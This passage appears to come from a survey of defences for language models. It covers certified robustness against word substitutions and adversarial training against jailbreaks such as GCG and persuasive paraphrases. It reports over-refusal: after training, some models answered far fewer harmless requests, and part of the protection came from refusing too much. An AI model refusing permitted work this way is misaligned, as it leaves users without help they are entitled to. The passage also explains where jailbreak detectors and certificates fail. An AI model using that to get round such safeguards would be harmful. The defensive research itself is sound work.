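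*SAFER* (2020) replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. If the lists for "funny" and "amusing" share nine of their ten entries, swapping one word for the other can change a label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it became more robust, and attributed the drop to synonym lists that connect unrelated words. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

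The defender can't run the model on every possible copy, so they estimate the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%. It guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong or useless. For example, if every copy hid every word, all texts of the same length would get the same answer, and no replacement could change it.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models against random rewordings of a prompt. This kind of guarantee is much weaker than one that covers every allowed edit, because an attacker can still search for the rare rewording that causes an error.

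### Edits outside the list

A certificate covers only the edits that the defender allowed for, so a correct certificate for substitutions gives no guarantee against insertions. In the film-review example, the three substitutions left a score of 0.2. If the attacker may also add one word with a weight of −0.3, the score falls to −0.1 and the model classifies the review as unfavourable.

The certified methods above share this limitation. Jia and colleagues cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions, Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrases, and *SAFER* leaves words outside its synonym lists to future work. Lists of word-for-word substitutes do not include paraphrases that reorder a sentence or replace a phrase with a single word.

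Longer lists of allowed substitutions can create new problems. Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat every word and its neighbours as the same word, which would guarantee robustness without computing any bounds. But neighbours have neighbours too, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model can't classify reviews if it can't tell those words apart. A certificate that covers antonyms has the same flaw, because it requires the model to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed.

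Free-form attacks are even harder to defend against. A jailbreak writer can put any token in any position, so the box for each position would have to contain the whole vocabulary, and the bounds would be too wide to prove anything. The set of possible prompts is still finite if their length is limited, but finiteness helps only when the set is small or has structure the defender can use.

### Certificates for language models

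Recent certificates for large language models use smoothing because it works without access to the model's parameters. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified GPT-3.5's answers against word substitutions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified detectors, which are language models instructed to flag harmful requests. The table gives the average number of replacements each certificate allows.

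| System and task | Replacements covered | Average number | Copies per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, film-review sentences | Words | 1.58 | 1,000 |
| GPT-3.5, news articles | Words | 3.51 | 1,000 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | Words | 1.16 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o, harmful requests | Any tokens | 2.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful requests | Any tokens | 1.54 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, requests with padding added | Any tokens after the first ten | 6.41 | 1,000,000 |

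For the first three results, Wang and colleagues had a language model shorten each text to its most important words, then calculated the certificate for the shortened version. An attacker who edits the original text might change which words are kept, and the certificate doesn't cover that. The method also replaces hidden words with synonyms. RanMASK hides a word completely, but a synonym of an attacker's word can still carry its meaning, so it isn't clear that the masking bound still applies.

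The detector results depend on an extremely low threshold. Chen and colleagues flag a request if the detector's average score over the random copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.000046. The version that masks each token with a probability of 10%, which gave GPT-4o a similar average certificate of 2.00, shows why the threshold matters. If an attacker replaces two tokens, the masks hide both in only 1% of copies. The certificate must hold even if the detector scores all the other copies as harmless, so even a perfect detector has a guaranteed average score of only 0.01. That passes a threshold of 0.000046 but not one of 0.1. In six representative settings, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero. A low threshold could also flag many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using harmless prompts, but they didn't measure the false-alarm rate independently.

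A certificate that covered many more than two token replacements would often be wrong, because changing only the action and its target, for instance, can turn a dangerous request into an innocent one. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens of each request could lose their information before the request stopped being harmful, and concluded that a certificate should allow 2.12 replacements on average. As with synonym attacks, the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed.

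The larger figure for padded requests is also too low for practical attacks. It covers about six replaced tokens, while Chen and colleagues added 20 in their own attacks.

### Training on real tokens or on embeddings

Adversarial training doesn't require a short list of possible edits, but it gives no certificate of robustness. A defender can train on altered texts made of real tokens or use PGD to perturb the embeddings. Finding real tokens that fool the model requires a slow search, while most of the vectors PGD produces don't correspond to any text.

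*MIXAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by paraphrasing a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the paraphrase. A perturbation of limited size can't turn the original request's embeddings into those of a paraphrase, so starting from the paraphrase exposes the model to a different region of embedding space. In training, about half the batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. The third column counts a request as broken if any of seven methods succeeded, including asking directly. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered. These requests were chosen because models often wrongly refuse them.

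| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | GCG | Any of seven methods | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG tokens | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings in separate batches | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed paraphrases | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
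| Perturbed paraphrases and GCG tokens | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on one kind of real text protected the model mainly against that kind. GCG training stopped GCG completely but left the model open to paraphrases, and paraphrase training did the reverse. Embedding training protected against GCG better than paraphrase training did, but at least one attack method still succeeded on 67.5% of requests.

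The combination protected the model more broadly. GCG's success rate fell from 85.0% to 12.5%, even though the training included no GCG examples. Across the four main models tested, the rate after combined training was between 5% and 22.5%. Combined training cost an estimated 11 dollars for Zephyr, compared with 20 for embedding training and 192 for GCG training. Adding some GCG examples raised the cost to about 80 dollars.

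Some of this protection comes from refusing too much. After combined training, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%. The tests also used standard attacks that weren't adapted to this defence, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that passed such tests.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on models that score texts, including reward models and the search models known as retrievers (which find passages) and rerankers (which reorder them). Success is easy to define for these models, because an attack works if a bad text outscores a good one or if irrelevant added text raises a score. The table shows attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The column for substitutes proposed by a language model tests an unseen attack,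 because none of the training methods included them.

| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Substitutes from a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
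| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on real edits helped more than training on embeddings, including against related edits left out of training. The unseen attack still nearly always succeeded, but it took more steps: an average of 49 against the ordinary model, 66 after embedding training, 76 after HotFlip training and 83 after all four. The attacker could take up to 512 steps and test 256 texts at each.

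Protection gained in training carried over least between swapped and inserted text. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised a reranker's score for a relevant passage 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, 21.8% after HotFlip training and 20.1% after embedding training. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with HotFlip swaps.

Embedding training did much better on chatbots in *MIXAT* than on these scoring models. The results aren't directly comparable because the attacks and training strengths differed. A chatbot can also resist unfamiliar attacks by refusing anything suspicious, while a scoring model has to rank every text it receives.

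The partial protection still had some practical value. Tamber and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the more robust reward model and with the ordinary one, then had another language model compare their answers. In one setting, the version trained with the more robust reward model won 46.1% of the comparisons and the other won 39.9%. The rest were ties.
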